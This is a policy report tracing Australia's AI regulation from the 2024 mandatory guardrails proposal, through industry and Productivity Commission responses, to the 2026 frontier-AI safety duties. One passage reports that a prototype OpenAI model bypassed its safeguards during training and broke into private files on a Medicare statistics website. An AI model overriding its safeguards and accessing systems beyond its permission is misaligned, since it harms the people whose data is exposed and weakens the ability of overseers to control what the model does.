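# The Australian Industry Group and Australia's 2025 shift away from mandatory AI guardrails

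## The 2024 guardrails proposal and Ai Group's first response

In September 2024 the Australian Government proposed binding rules for high-risk uses of artificial intelligence. Fifteen months later it chose to rely on existing law instead, and in 2026 it returned to binding rules, this time for the companies that build the most advanced models. The Australian Industry Group, a national employer association, commented on the original proposal and later welcomed the decision to rely on existing law. The "Ai" in its short name, Ai Group, stands for "Australian Industry", not artificial intelligence.

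Ai Group has acted for employers for about 150 years, and Innes Willox is its chief executive. According to its *Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024), a submission to a House of Representatives committee, the association and its partner organisations together reach more than 60,000 businesses with over a million staff. These range from multinationals to family firms, and Ai Group wrote about them mainly as users of AI. In its 2024 skills survey, 37% of businesses were looking to AI for analytics and 36% for cheaper operations, while 41% were not yet engaging with it. Rules on AI matter to Ai Group because its members use the technology, and also because it argues for employers over workplace law and AI is now used in hiring, rostering and performance review.

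### What the government proposed

The proposal grew out of a 2023 discussion paper and an interim response in January 2024, in which the government concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources then proposed ten duties, called "mandatory guardrails", for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. Australian law on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination already applied to AI, but the department objected that much of this law operates after the harm, assumes that a human made the decision, and leaves injured people to prove what happened inside a system they cannot inspect. The guardrails would apply while developers were building a system and before customers used it.

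A system could count as high-risk because of how it was used. An organisation would have to consider possible harm to people's human rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups (including cultural groups), and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would also have to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. The department preferred these principles to a fixed list of uses like the European Union's, because a list can include harmless applications, but it invited respondents to argue for a list. In its workplace examples, software that judges from a CV whether someone suits a job would be high-risk. Automated rostering could be high-risk, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. A tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be.

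The department proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind chatbots, whatever their use. Nobody can predict every use of such a model, and the department worried that by the time a harm became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it. In the same document, it asked whether covering all GPAI models was too broad, and whether a threshold would work better, such as 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations.

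In plain words, the ten guardrails would have required organisations to:

1. publish who answers for the AI system and how the organisation will comply with the rules;
2. run a process for finding and reducing risks;
3. secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test it before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can understand it, oversee it and step in;
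6. tell people when AI helps to decide something about them or when they are dealing with AI, and make AI-generated content detectable;
7. give people a way to complain about an outcome or challenge it;
8. pass on what other firms in the supply chain need to know to manage risk;
9. keep records that let an outsider check compliance;
10. assess the system against the other guardrails before it goes on the market, certify the result, and repeat the exercise periodically.

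Suppose a retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. Before the sale, the developer would have to trace and evaluate the training data, test the tool against measures that suit its purpose, such as fairness between men and women, and build in a way for a recruiter to review and reverse its rankings. It would complete the conformity assessment, which the department thought developers might carry out themselves or leave to a third party or a regulator. It would also give the retailer a summary of what the tool does well, where it fails and what data went into it.

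The retailer would have to name the people responsible for the tool, follow the developer's instructions, manage risks specific to its own hiring that the developer might not know about, and train recruiters to read the rankings critically. It would also have to tell applicants that AI played a part in the decision and give them a way to complain. If the tool began marking down applicants from one suburb, for example, the retailer would have to report this to the developer, which would have a continuing duty to monitor and refine the product. Retraining the tool on the retailer's own staff records might require a new conformity assessment. The department had not settled how much a buyer could alter a system before becoming a developer itself.

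If the tool ran on a third company's GPAI model, that company would also have duties, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

### Three ways to make it law

The department left open how Parliament should give the guardrails legal force. Under Option 1, the domain-specific approach, agencies would review their own laws and add the guardrails where they were missing. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and government could learn as it went. But agencies might define the same terms differently or give AI a low priority. Duties that apply before sale could also be added only to laws that could already accommodate them, such as the law on medical products.

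Option 2 would add a framework law containing a single set of definitions, guardrails and thresholds. Its provisions would take effect only once other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would enforce them with their existing penalties. Option 3 would create a single AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Sector rules would apply instead of the Act where they already served the same purpose. The department thought this option risked duplication and expected that finding or creating the regulator would take time and money.

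The options differ most in whether they reach developers. Employment and discrimination law already bind the retailer in the example, but they apply less directly to the software company, and less directly still to the maker of the underlying model. The department acknowledged that Options 1 and 2 could not go beyond the scope of the laws Parliament amended, so there might be no suitable law in which to include a duty to test the tool before selling it. Option 3 would have imposed that duty directly.

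### The submission of 4 October 2024

Ai Group lodged its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* on 4 October 2024 (Ai Group, 2024). Louise McGrath, its head of industry development and policy, signed the submission and commended the government in both the introduction and the conclusion. Such praise is routine in letters to government, so the comments on individual guardrails are better evidence of the association's position.

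Most of Ai Group's comments on the guardrails were favourable. It agreed that organisations should establish and publish accountability processes, described risk management as "critical" and continuous testing as "vital", and supported the measures on data and transparency. It considered record keeping necessary and conformity assessment valuable, and proposed that government run a certification program for organisations that complied. In discussing decisions made without human oversight, it recommended a legal requirement to offer accessible channels for redress. It also listed ways small firms might gain from the rules, including customers' trust and easier entry to foreign markets with similar standards, which suggests that it was not opposed to all binding duties.

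Ai Group's conditions were substantial, though. It accepted the principles for identifying high-risk AI but objected to treating risk as all or nothing, and offered Australia's fire danger ratings as a model of graded warnings that people understand and act on. The objection has some merit, because although the department asked organisations to weigh severity, the answer was still yes or no, and a yes brought the full set of guardrails. Ai Group called the inclusion of GPAI models "understandable" but asked for clearer indicators, because a model might be used in many industries and still be capable of very little.

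Ai Group's response mentions small and medium-sized firms under nearly every heading. Ai Group feared that these firms would have to spend money meant for research or expansion on compliance staff or consultants, while large competitors would absorb the same costs easily. It asked for grants, templates, simpler reporting, a phased start and a task force to consult small firms. It gave no estimate of compliance costs to support its argument. The department had already accepted part of this argument by asking how to reduce the burden on smaller businesses and suggesting that they might keep less detailed records, as in the EU.

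Ai Group objected most sharply to the duty on sellers and buyers to keep sharing information. In the hiring example, the software company and the retailer would have to do so for as long as the tool was in use. Ai Group argued that this would tie two businesses together for longer than a sale normally warrants, and would discourage small firms from building AI at all. It also warned that sharing test data and performance measures could expose trade secrets or customers' personal information. It proposed standard confidentiality agreements, anonymised data and simpler reporting forms, all of which would leave the duty in place. The department had written that any exchange of information must take account of trade secrets. Ai Group's position was somewhat inconsistent, because it also wanted a central government repository for test results and serious incidents, which would need the same protections.

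Ai Group recommended "a blend of Option 1 and Option 2" as the legal route. It reasoned that a framework would bring consistency but that some domains, particularly workplace relations, needed specific treatment to avoid unintended consequences. It did not explain how the blend would work. Since a framework law already depends on amendments to other laws, Ai Group most likely meant common definitions that some areas could depart from. It did not discuss what this would mean for developers. The department had observed that many existing laws place their obligations on the businesses that use AI, so the blend could have left Ai Group's own members, as users, with more of the burden than a single AI Act would.

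The exception for workplace relations was large, because hiring, rostering and performance evaluation were among the department's main examples of high-risk AI. Ai Group argued for the exception by pointing to the many legal obligations employers already face, from industrial awards to surveillance and anti-discrimination statutes. It also cited its survey of businesses, in which 15% expected AI to bring a net increase in their headcount, 62% expected no net change and 23% expected a net decrease. Ai Group stressed the 62%, but more of the remaining businesses expected cuts than growth. The percentages also count businesses rather than jobs, so they cannot show whether total employment would rise or fall.

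The submission amounts to conditional acceptance. Ai Group recommended a route that involved new legislation, endorsed most of the duties and made requests that government could have met without abandoning the scheme. It gave no separate heading to two of the ten guardrails, human oversight and the sharing of information along the supply chain, but it addressed the second through its objections on confidentiality.

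### Earlier statements

Ai Group had been much less accommodating about the workplace four months earlier. In its June 2024 submission to the House committee, it wrote that the workplace relations system "requires no change nor the imposition of any guardrails", except to make it more flexible for employers. It compared AI with personal computers, email and the internet, which it thought had changed work without any need to rewrite the legal framework. Unfair dismissal law would still oblige an employer to hear an employee's side, even if software had raised the complaint, and awards already required consultation over technological change.

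That argument is stronger for people who already have a job than for people applying for one. An applicant rejected by a CV tool has no dismissal to contest and must rely mainly on discrimination law, where it is hardest to see how the system works. Ai Group suggested in June that AI could reduce bias in recruitment, for example by disregarding career breaks. The department cited a hiring program that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men. AI could have either effect, and an employer would find out which through the kind of testing the guardrails required.

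The June and October documents are consistent if the October request for a "specific approach" to workplace relations was a milder version of the June position. This reading is an inference, because Ai Group did not say in October what the approach should contain. The difference in tone may also partly reflect who wrote them. The contact for the June submission was a specialist in workplace relations policy, while McGrath was responsible for industry development.

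Ai Group's general preference for light rules can be traced to *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2020), its response to an earlier government's consultation. It favoured technical standards and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision. It wanted regulatory barriers only where they would clearly leave the community better off, though it said it did not want to give "free rein" to rogue operators. It also complained that agencies were running overlapping consultations that might produce conflicting rules, which helps to explain why a framework law had some appeal for it four years later. The October 2024 submission was more open to binding rules than the 2020 response, but it is hard to tell when Ai Group's position changed because it is unclear whether it answered the 2023 discussion paper.

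There is also no sign that Ai Group made a written submission to the Senate's 2024 inquiry into AI. The Parliament of Australia's list of submissions, *Appendix 1*, does not name Ai Group, although some entries are confidential or withhold the author's name, and witnesses can appear at hearings without lodging a submission. Other business groups did take part, including the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), whose *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supported regulation that stayed responsive and fit for purpose. The senators went further than Ai Group had, calling for dedicated legislation on high-risk AI across the whole economy, as iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. This is close to the single AI Act that Ai Group had left out of its blend.

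## The Productivity Commission's call for a pause in August 2025

Ten months after Ai Group lodged its submission, the government had still not introduced a bill to enact the guardrails. On 5 August 2025, the interim version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) urged the government to stop work on them. The report came from one of five inquiries into slow productivity growth that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked the Productivity Commission (PC) to hold. The PC is an independent body that advises the Australian Government on economic, social and environmental policy but has no power to decide it. It published the interim report to invite comment.

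### Three draft recommendations

In draft recommendation 1.1, the Productivity Commission asked the government to complete, publish and act on its "gap analyses", which are reviews of whether existing law already covers a risk that AI creates or worsens, and to immediately begin any necessary reviews that had not started. Under recommendation 1.2, AI-specific law would be a last resort, used only if the government could not adapt existing law and if technology-neutral law (which regulates conduct or harm whatever tool is used) was not feasible. In recommendation 1.3, the Commission asked the government to pause all steps towards mandating the guardrails until the reviews were complete, and said that even then the guardrails should apply only to harms that no other law could deal with.

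In a gap analysis, the regulator already responsible for a field asks how people use AI there, how much harm this adds to what would happen anyway, and who can control the risk. It also asks whether current law covers the risk, or could with better guidance or enforcement. A review of software that ranks job applicants would compare it with the bias that human recruiters already show. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission knew of two finished public reviews, by the health department and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. Treasury's review of consumer law and the Attorney-General's Department's work on copyright had not yet produced public results.

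The Productivity Commission set no deadline for the rest of the reviews and was unclear about how long the pause should last. In its recommendation, the pause would last until the reviews were complete, but in the accompanying text the Commission also wanted the government to have acted on them. That could mean waiting for Parliament to amend several laws.

The Productivity Commission based its case for a pause on dividing high-risk uses of AI into three classes. The Commission argued that existing law, with some amendment, can control the first class, which includes privacy problems. The second class needs new laws that are not specific to AI, such as the one Parliament passed in 2024 making it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Only the third class, where no technology-neutral solution exists, needs rules specific to AI.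 The guardrails would have applied to all three, so the Commission expected that many companies would have to comply with two sets of rules to achieve the same result.

This argument is persuasive, but it is nearly true by definition, because the guardrails add little if other law controls a risk adequately. It does not establish how many uses fall into each class, which the reviews were meant to find out. Uses in the first two classes also stay uncontrolled until Parliament makes the necessary changes.

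The PC's main example was medical devices. The TGA had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules, so the maker of an AI diagnostic tool might have to prove the same things twice, with no gain in safety. But medical devices are an unusually favourable example because a regulator already controls their entry to the market, whereas hiring software faces no comparable check. Sector rules would also have taken precedence in such cases under the department's single AI Act. The example therefore supports exempting medical devices more strongly than it supports pausing the guardrails everywhere.

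The Productivity Commission (PC) also worried about uncertainty. New rules might overlap with existing ones and need testing in court, and a threshold for general-purpose models could cover ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The AIIA told the inquiry that unfinished lawmaking was dampening investment, and the software company MYOB wanted to know the guardrails' status, their timing and who would carry the legal risk. The PC acknowledged that it was hard to know how much such concerns had reduced investment, because little evidence compared Australia with similar countries. The complaints were also partly about indecision, which an open-ended pause would prolong. The PC proposed that the government announce a strong preference for technology-neutral law, so that firms could treat a broad AI law as unlikely.

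### What the $116 billion measures

In its announcement, the Productivity Commission put the likely gain from AI at more than $116 billion over the next decade. Commissioner Stephen King warned there that economy-wide rules aimed at AI "could see Australia fall behind the curve". The Commission did not calculate how much the guardrails would cost, so the $116 billion is not an estimate of that cost.

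The Productivity Commission calculated AI's effect on multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It started from a low estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of the economy that AI will affect by the average gain in the affected tasks. The Commission then changed two of his assumptions.

| Step | Acemoglu | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
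| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in affected tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain in multifactor productivity over a decade | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The 70% is the average of two guesses, that AI will be worth its cost in 50% of cases where a firm builds its own system and in 90% where it buys a ready-made one. The larger gain per task comes from assuming that half of all uses save capital as well as labour. Dividing 2.3% by labour's share of income, 53%, gives a rise in labour productivity of about 4.3%. On Australia's 2023–24 GDP of $2.67 trillion, that is $116 billion. Because the $116 billion is a percentage of one year's GDP, it is best read as extra output per year once the gains have arrived, although "over the next decade" sounds like a ten-year total.

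Most of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes from the assumption about how often AI is profitable to use. Replacing the PC's 70% with 23%, while keeping its other assumptions, lowers the gain to about 0.75%. The PC's estimate could just as easily be too low. Other studies estimated gains as high as 13%, and the PC noted that most of the evidence on individual tasks came from earlier, weaker AI models.

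Neither possibility has much bearing on the pause. The PC said in an appendix that it could not estimate the effect of its AI reforms directly, and offered the $116 billion as a benchmark. Calculating the cost of the guardrails from that figure would require knowing how much AI use they would prevent. If they cost Australia 5% of the gain, the loss would be about $6 billion a year, to be weighed against the harm they averted. But the PC had no evidence for 5% or any other number. The estimate also covers all AI use, including uses such as drafting emails that the guardrails would mostly have left alone.

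### The PC's position in 2024

Little of this reasoning was new. The PC had published much of it in January 2024 and had answered the same consultation as Ai Group with *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). It proposed that government first check whether existing law deals with a risk, then amend that law if it does not, and write new law only if the benefits exceed the costs. It also wanted government to compare AI with realistic alternatives, such as a competent human driver for a self-driving car. For a diagnostic tool in a remote town, the alternative may be no specialist at all. For general-purpose models, the PC thought it better to "wait and see" than to regulate hypothetical harms.

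The Productivity Commission (PC) ruled out a single AI Act, saw advantages in amending existing laws field by field, and was open to a framework law if it brought more consistency. Its position on the legal route was close to that of Ai Group, which had asked for a blend of the last two options. They differed more on the guardrails themselves, since Ai Group endorsed most of them while the PC doubted that many risks needed new rules. The PC did not ask for a pause in 2024, but its 2025 report turned a general preference about the order of work into advice to stop a particular project.

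### Ai Group's two media releases

Ai Group welcomed the report in a media release soon after it came out. Innes Willox praised the conclusion in favour of "regulating the behaviours, not the technology", and argued that existing rules cover many of the behaviours people cite as risks of AI, such as misinformation, discrimination and unfair practices. A business that misrepresents its products breaks the law whether it uses a fax machine or an AI tool. In the second half of the release, Willox complained that privacy rules reduced businesses to ticking boxes without giving anyone real control over their data, and called on government to harmonise and digitise its own data collection. Willox mentioned neither the guardrails nor the pause.

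The argument works well for misrepresentation, because consumer law applies to sellers whatever tools they use. It works less well for misinformation, because consumer law covers business conduct and would not normally apply to a fabricated political video. Discrimination in hiring is already unlawful, but Willox did not address the department's complaint that a rejected applicant would struggle to prove it.

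Later in 2025 Ai Group published a report on AI adoption, written with the government's National AI Centre. In the media release, Ai Group repeated Willox's statement, this time saying that it "strongly supports" the PC's conclusion. The report presented six companies as examples of using AI to support workers rather than replace them, with benefits such as less physical strain and more reliable machinery. Willox said that Australian companies were showing how to adopt AI ethically and in partnership with their people. Because the six companies were chosen for their success, they are useful models for other firms, but they cannot show how a typical employer behaves without binding rules.

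Ai Group's position had changed mostly in emphasis since October 2024, when it discussed how to make the guardrails workable. In 2025 it argued that existing law already provided much of the regulation needed. It had made a similar argument about workplace law to the House committee in June 2024, and now applied it to AI in general. Ai Group did not withdraw its earlier support for particular guardrails in either release, and it did not explicitly endorse the pause.

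Some of the difference may arise because the 2024 submission answered detailed questions from a department that had already proposed guardrails, whereas a media release has room for one or two points. Still, Ai Group chose which points to make, and it left out the duties it had supported a year earlier.

### Objections and the final report

Two expert submissions of 15 September 2025 attacked the PC's reasoning from different directions. The Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) challenged its assumption that AI is an ordinary technology. The institute, a non-profit research body, suggested replacing "AI" in the recommendations with a new form of transport, and observed that nothing else would need to change. It thought the approach suitable for older systems such as credit scoring, but argued that the most advanced AI differs in three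 ways:

- Its abilities can change quickly and unpredictably, so a review may be out of date before government acts on it.
- It has no fixed purpose, so a review of known uses will miss the uses that people discover afterwards.
- Even its developers understand little of how it works internally, so regulators may be unable to assess the risk.

The second point is the strongest objection to the PC's case. Gap analyses examine one use at a time, so they suit general-purpose models badly, as the department had recognised. The first point also applies partly to the guardrails, since rules drafted in 2024 can go out of date. The Gradient Institute seems to have recognised this, as it did not necessarily want broad mandatory rules at once and gave priority to a national body that would research and monitor advanced AI.

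In the AI chapter of its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Productivity Commission welcomed the government's new AI Safety Institute, which was to test AI and share information about its risks. The Commission expected the new body to help the agencies carrying out reviews. The chapter did not respond to the Gradient Institute by name. The new body's help would provide some of the capacity that the Gradient Institute wanted, but it does not explain how a review could cover uses that do not exist yet.

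In the other submission, *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) accepted more of the PC's principles but disputed the delay. Writing for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, they agreed that technology-neutral law should be the default, but considered a comprehensive review of Australian law "Herculean" and unnecessary. They wanted a quick review of the most serious risks while work on the guardrails continued, followed by a framework law with common definitions that other laws could depart from. Under that law, whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI would be presumed liable for its effects unless they showed otherwise. Apart from that presumption, the plan resembles the blend that Ai Group had recommended in 2024.

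Davis and colleagues also objected that the PC had put a figure on AI's benefits but not its harms. They suggested that AI might be adding around $500 million a year to Australians' losses from scams. This rough figure extrapolates from a few months of 2025 and attributes the whole increase to AI. Duties on legitimate businesses would also do little to stop criminals. Their other main example was Robodebt, a government scheme that automatically issued false welfare debts. It was supposed to save $1.7 billion but led to $2.4 billion in payouts. As they acknowledged, Robodebt used a crude algorithm, not AI. A law confined to AI might therefore have missed it, which rather supports the PC's preference for technology-neutral rules. Their general point still holds, because a cost-benefit case for a pause needs an estimate of the harm that occurs during it.

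In reply to the proposal for parallel work, the Productivity Commission argued that if guardrails were designed before the reviews were finished, it would be unclear how they fit with other law. This is a fair criticism of the 2024 draft, but Davis and colleagues had proposed that the two processes inform each other, and the Commission did not explain why early findings could not shape the drafting. The Commission also considered a single solution to liability too rigid, because in some high-risk uses it is already clear who is responsible, and in others the guardrails would not resolve the difficulties.

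The PC dated its final report 10 December 2025, eight days after the government released its National AI Plan, and published it on 19 December, according to *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, by the law firm Mallesons. The PC kept the first two recommendations with small changes. It dropped the separate recommendation for a pause because the government had by then moved away from the guardrails. Instead, recommendation 1.2 named the guardrails, alongside the European Union's AI Act, as the kind of law to consider only as a last resort.

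Some of the changes moderated the PC's position. It now accepted AI-specific law where technology-neutral law would be inadequate, and not only where technology-neutral law was not feasible. In August it had called AI-specific regulation "rare", but in December it found "no consensus" among the OECD's 38 mostly rich members. Places with broad AI laws produced 35% of OECD GDP, and those with no AI law in force produced 49%. The PC also added a low-end figure of $26 billion for AI's benefits.

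The PC's new objection, that the guardrails regulated processes such as testing and risk management and so did not directly prevent harm, was less convincing. The medical device rules it cited as adequate contained close parallels to all ten guardrails.

By December, Treasury had finished its review of consumer law, where Willox's argument was strongest. The review found that the definition of "manufacturer" might need amending to clarify what each business in an AI supply chain must do. The PC treated this as a gap that government could close without an AI law. The PC still set no deadline for the remaining reviews, and it left the government free to return to the guardrails once those reviews were done.

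## The December 2025 National AI Plan and the return to binding rules in 2026

The government released its *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) on 2 December 2025. The plan described Australia's laws as strong and "largely technology-neutral", and made them the foundation for dealing with the risks of AI. Existing regulators would remain in charge of their fields. The plan contained no general AI law, and its approach was close to what the Productivity Commission had recommended in August.

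### What took the place of the guardrails

The department listed separate pieces of work on particular laws instead of ten duties for all high-risk AI. The government would consult the states and territories on the minor clarifications to consumer law that Treasury's review had identified. The Attorney-General was modernising the Privacy Act. The government had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let AI developers copy works for training without the owners' permission, and was consulting on other copyright changes. The department also listed two health reviews that the Productivity Commission had counted as finished months earlier, and set no deadlines for the other work.

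Some of these measures were binding. The Online Safety Act already provided for enforceable industry codes, and the department also counted the 2024 law against sexual deepfakes. The government was considering restrictions on apps that generate fake nude images, and reforms to tackle algorithmic bias. The plan dealt with harms one at a time, but it did not amount to deregulation.

For most businesses, though, the new material was advice. On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre had published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which sets out six practices for developing and using AI responsibly and includes policy templates that a small firm can edit. A separate guide recommends labels, watermarks and metadata for AI-generated content. The 2024 proposal would have legally required such content to be detectable.

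A retailer that buys a tool to rank job applicants would notice little change, and discrimination law would still apply to it. The software company selling the tool could follow the guidance, but no new rule would require it to test for bias before the sale. The department named bias and surveillance among the risks of using AI to hire and manage staff.

A partial remedy was already law. As the Australian Government (2026) noted in its response to the Senate's AI inquiry, from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. This requirement is weaker than the transparency guardrail because a rejected applicant would have to look for the policy. It may also not cover cases where a recruiter makes the final choice from the tool's ranking.

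### The AI Safety Institute

The main new body in the plan was the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its staff are to test and monitor advanced models, examining their capabilities and how developers build them, and to gather information on the harm AI causes in use. They also publish research and advise ministers and regulators. Regulators are supposed to report any gaps they find in the law to the AISI. The Australian Government put the funding at $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and $7.9 million a year after that.

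The AISI cannot make rules or punish anyone. The government wrote in its response to the Senate that the AISI "will not be a regulator". The AISI can warn a regulator that a company may be breaking the law, and the regulator then decides what to do. The government described no power to demand access to a model or to delay a release, so any testing before release would depend on the developer's cooperation.

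This limit matters most for general-purpose models, which the department had wanted to regulate in 2024 regardless of their use. Under the plan, the government might learn that a model was dangerous but have no law requiring its developer to act. The AISI was also set up slowly. In a commentary of 22 July 2026, the academic Henry Fraser described the appointment of its general manager as recent, though he welcomed the "renewed energy" in AI policy (Fraser, 2026).

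### A proposal that nobody withdrew

The National AI Plan did not mention the 2024 guardrails proposal, so the guardrails formally remained available. In their foreword, the responsible ministers, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, wrote that legislation needed to keep up with technological change. Elsewhere in the plan, the government promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

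In practice the government had chosen an alternative to mandatory guardrails, and the Productivity Commission treated that choice as made in its final report. Because the department did not discuss the guardrails, it never explained why it had changed its mind or answered its own 2024 objections to relying on existing law. Reviews of each law might eventually answer those objections, but most of the reviews were unfinished.

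### Ai Group's welcome, and what unions received

Ai Group praised the plan as "pragmatic and impactful". Innes Willox was pleased that the government "shares our view" that existing technology-neutral law was robust enough to protect people and businesses from the "perceived dangers" of AI. He called the AISI a "dynamic safety net" that would keep regulators informed as the technology changed. He also credited the plan with "measured guardrails", although it imposed none of the ten mandatory guardrails proposed earlier.

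Willox overstated the agreement. The department had written that existing protections could address "many risks", that regulation had to keep pace, and that several laws might need amending. "Safety net" also overstates the role of an institute whose job is to inform other agencies, because information alone will not stop a harm that no existing law covers.

The view Willox attributed to Ai Group is closer to its August 2025 media release than to its October 2024 submission, which he did not mention. Much of the statement was about productivity, data centres and AI adoption, so the lack of detail on regulation is not surprising. But by then Ai Group was publicly arguing that existing laws were sufficient, fourteen months after it had proposed supplementing them.

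The department wrote that workers and unions "must have a strong voice" in how employers adopt AI. It said employers should consult staff meaningfully, including on the design of systems, and be open about how algorithmic tools measure and manage people's work. The AISI would also consult unions, business and researchers. None of this created a new legal right or imposed a new legal duty on employers.

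The more consequential item for Ai Group was a commitment to analyse whether workplace relations law responds adequately to AI. This left unresolved a question that Ai Group had tried to settle in its June 2024 submission. By the time the government responded to the Senate, it was also supporting a House inquiry into whether the National Employment Standards, the minimum conditions for employees, suit the changing nature of work. Willox's statement on the plan did not mention unions or workplace law.

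### The reply to the Senate committee

The Senate inquiry had instead called for a single AI Act. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended that the Act define high-risk AI by principles, supplemented by a list of examples that explicitly names general-purpose models.

The government tabled its response about sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. It responded by theme rather than to each recommendation. It grouped the three recommendations on AI legislation with nine others in a chapter on safety and regulation, and neither accepted nor rejected them. It wrote that a "comprehensive regulatory approach is essential", then described the approach in the National AI Plan, which builds on established laws with support from the AISI. The government would presumably have announced an AI Act here if it intended to draft one, so the response is best read as an implicit refusal.

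### Binding rules for data centres

The first step back towards binding rules came in March 2026, when the government released expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, treats them as a forerunner of the policy announced in July. The expectations were not binding, and in its response to the Senate, dated the same month, the government still described its planned data centre principles as "voluntary".

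On 15 July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney. His media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, sets out the main requirements. Operators of large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of grid connection costs. They would also have to cut their power use when the grid needed it, and use water as efficiently as possible. An Office of AI, which opened that day in the Prime Minister's department, would draft the standards, with legislation expected in early 2027.

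The standards had little to do with what AI systems do, despite their name. The release listed safety among the requirements and included a promise that artists would have control over the use of their work in training, but its specific obligations covered electricity and water. In the speech, Albanese warned against handing Australia's sovereignty to "foreign monopolies", as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported, but insisted that the government was still serious about attracting investment in frontier AI, the most advanced models.

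The following week a group of ministers issued a list of AI safety priorities. According to Fraser, these included a duty of care for digital services, more privacy reform, AI safety at work, and pricing based on surveillance of customers. Like the plan, the priorities dealt with AI through laws on particular subjects. By July the government had become willing to impose binding rules on AI companies as builders and users of infrastructure, but it had not returned to general rules for AI systems.

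In a statement for Ai Group responding to the July announcement, Willox said it was "sensible" to put coordination in the Prime Minister's department because AI affected employment, energy, land use and much else. Ai Group wanted quick decisions and a clear signal about whether employers and investors would face a "heavy or hidden hand". It warned that "over-regulation would only diminish Australia's competitiveness", and that data centre investment would go elsewhere if Australia did not welcome it.

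The statement contained no estimate of what the standards would cost, and Willox did not say which of them would count as over-regulation. Ai Group conceded to critics of data centres that operators needed to show that their projects benefited the wider community. It did not repeat its December claim that existing law was robust enough.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, before any of these announcements, a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website that published statistics from Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The model bypassed its safeguards during training and reached a section of the site holding private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general email inbox that officials checked once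 a day.

The case exposed two weaknesses in relying on existing law. Breaking into a computer is already a crime, but such offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and there is no suggestion that anyone at OpenAI told the model to enter the portal. The government also had no specific rule requiring an AI company to report an intrusion promptly, and the delay in reporting this one kept it from investigating sooner.

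The 2024 guardrails might not have prevented the breach either. Their testing and security duties would have covered general-purpose models, but the formal assessment was due before a system went on the market, and this model was a prototype still in training. The breach is better evidence for rules on how companies develop frontier models than for the whole 2024 scheme, since parts of that scheme, such as a requirement to tell job applicants about AI, would have made no difference.

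Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, with members from both major parties. In October the committee sent Albanese early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarised. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, thereby accepting in advance part of the new rules that would bind it.

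### The duties announced in November

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. In a summary for a privacy professionals' association, White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described six requirements, two of which overlap:

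- adopt additional cybersecurity safeguards;
- assess the risks of their systems;
- report incidents to the government;
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- allow third parties to evaluate their models;
- keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

The government also released a rapid review of how it handles AI cyber breaches and accepted all 18 recommendations. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), one was to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour, meaning model conduct the developer did not intend, as well as cyber incidents. The review also raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Accepting a recommendation to consider a measure does not commit the government to adopting it, so the November duties are a better guide to what it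 has decided.

The duties and the regulator both depend on future legislation. Parliament will have to define a frontier company, and the department raised a similar question in 2024 when it suggested computing thresholds for general-purpose models. The size of the penalties also matters because the government wants these companies to invest. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, and the news agency AAP, in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), described ministers as walking a tightrope between punishing poor safety and discouraging investment.

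The November proposal is much narrower than the 2024 one in whom it binds, but in some respects it asks more of those companies.

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and makers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Testing | Mostly by the organisation itself, with outside assessment possible | Independent evaluation of models |
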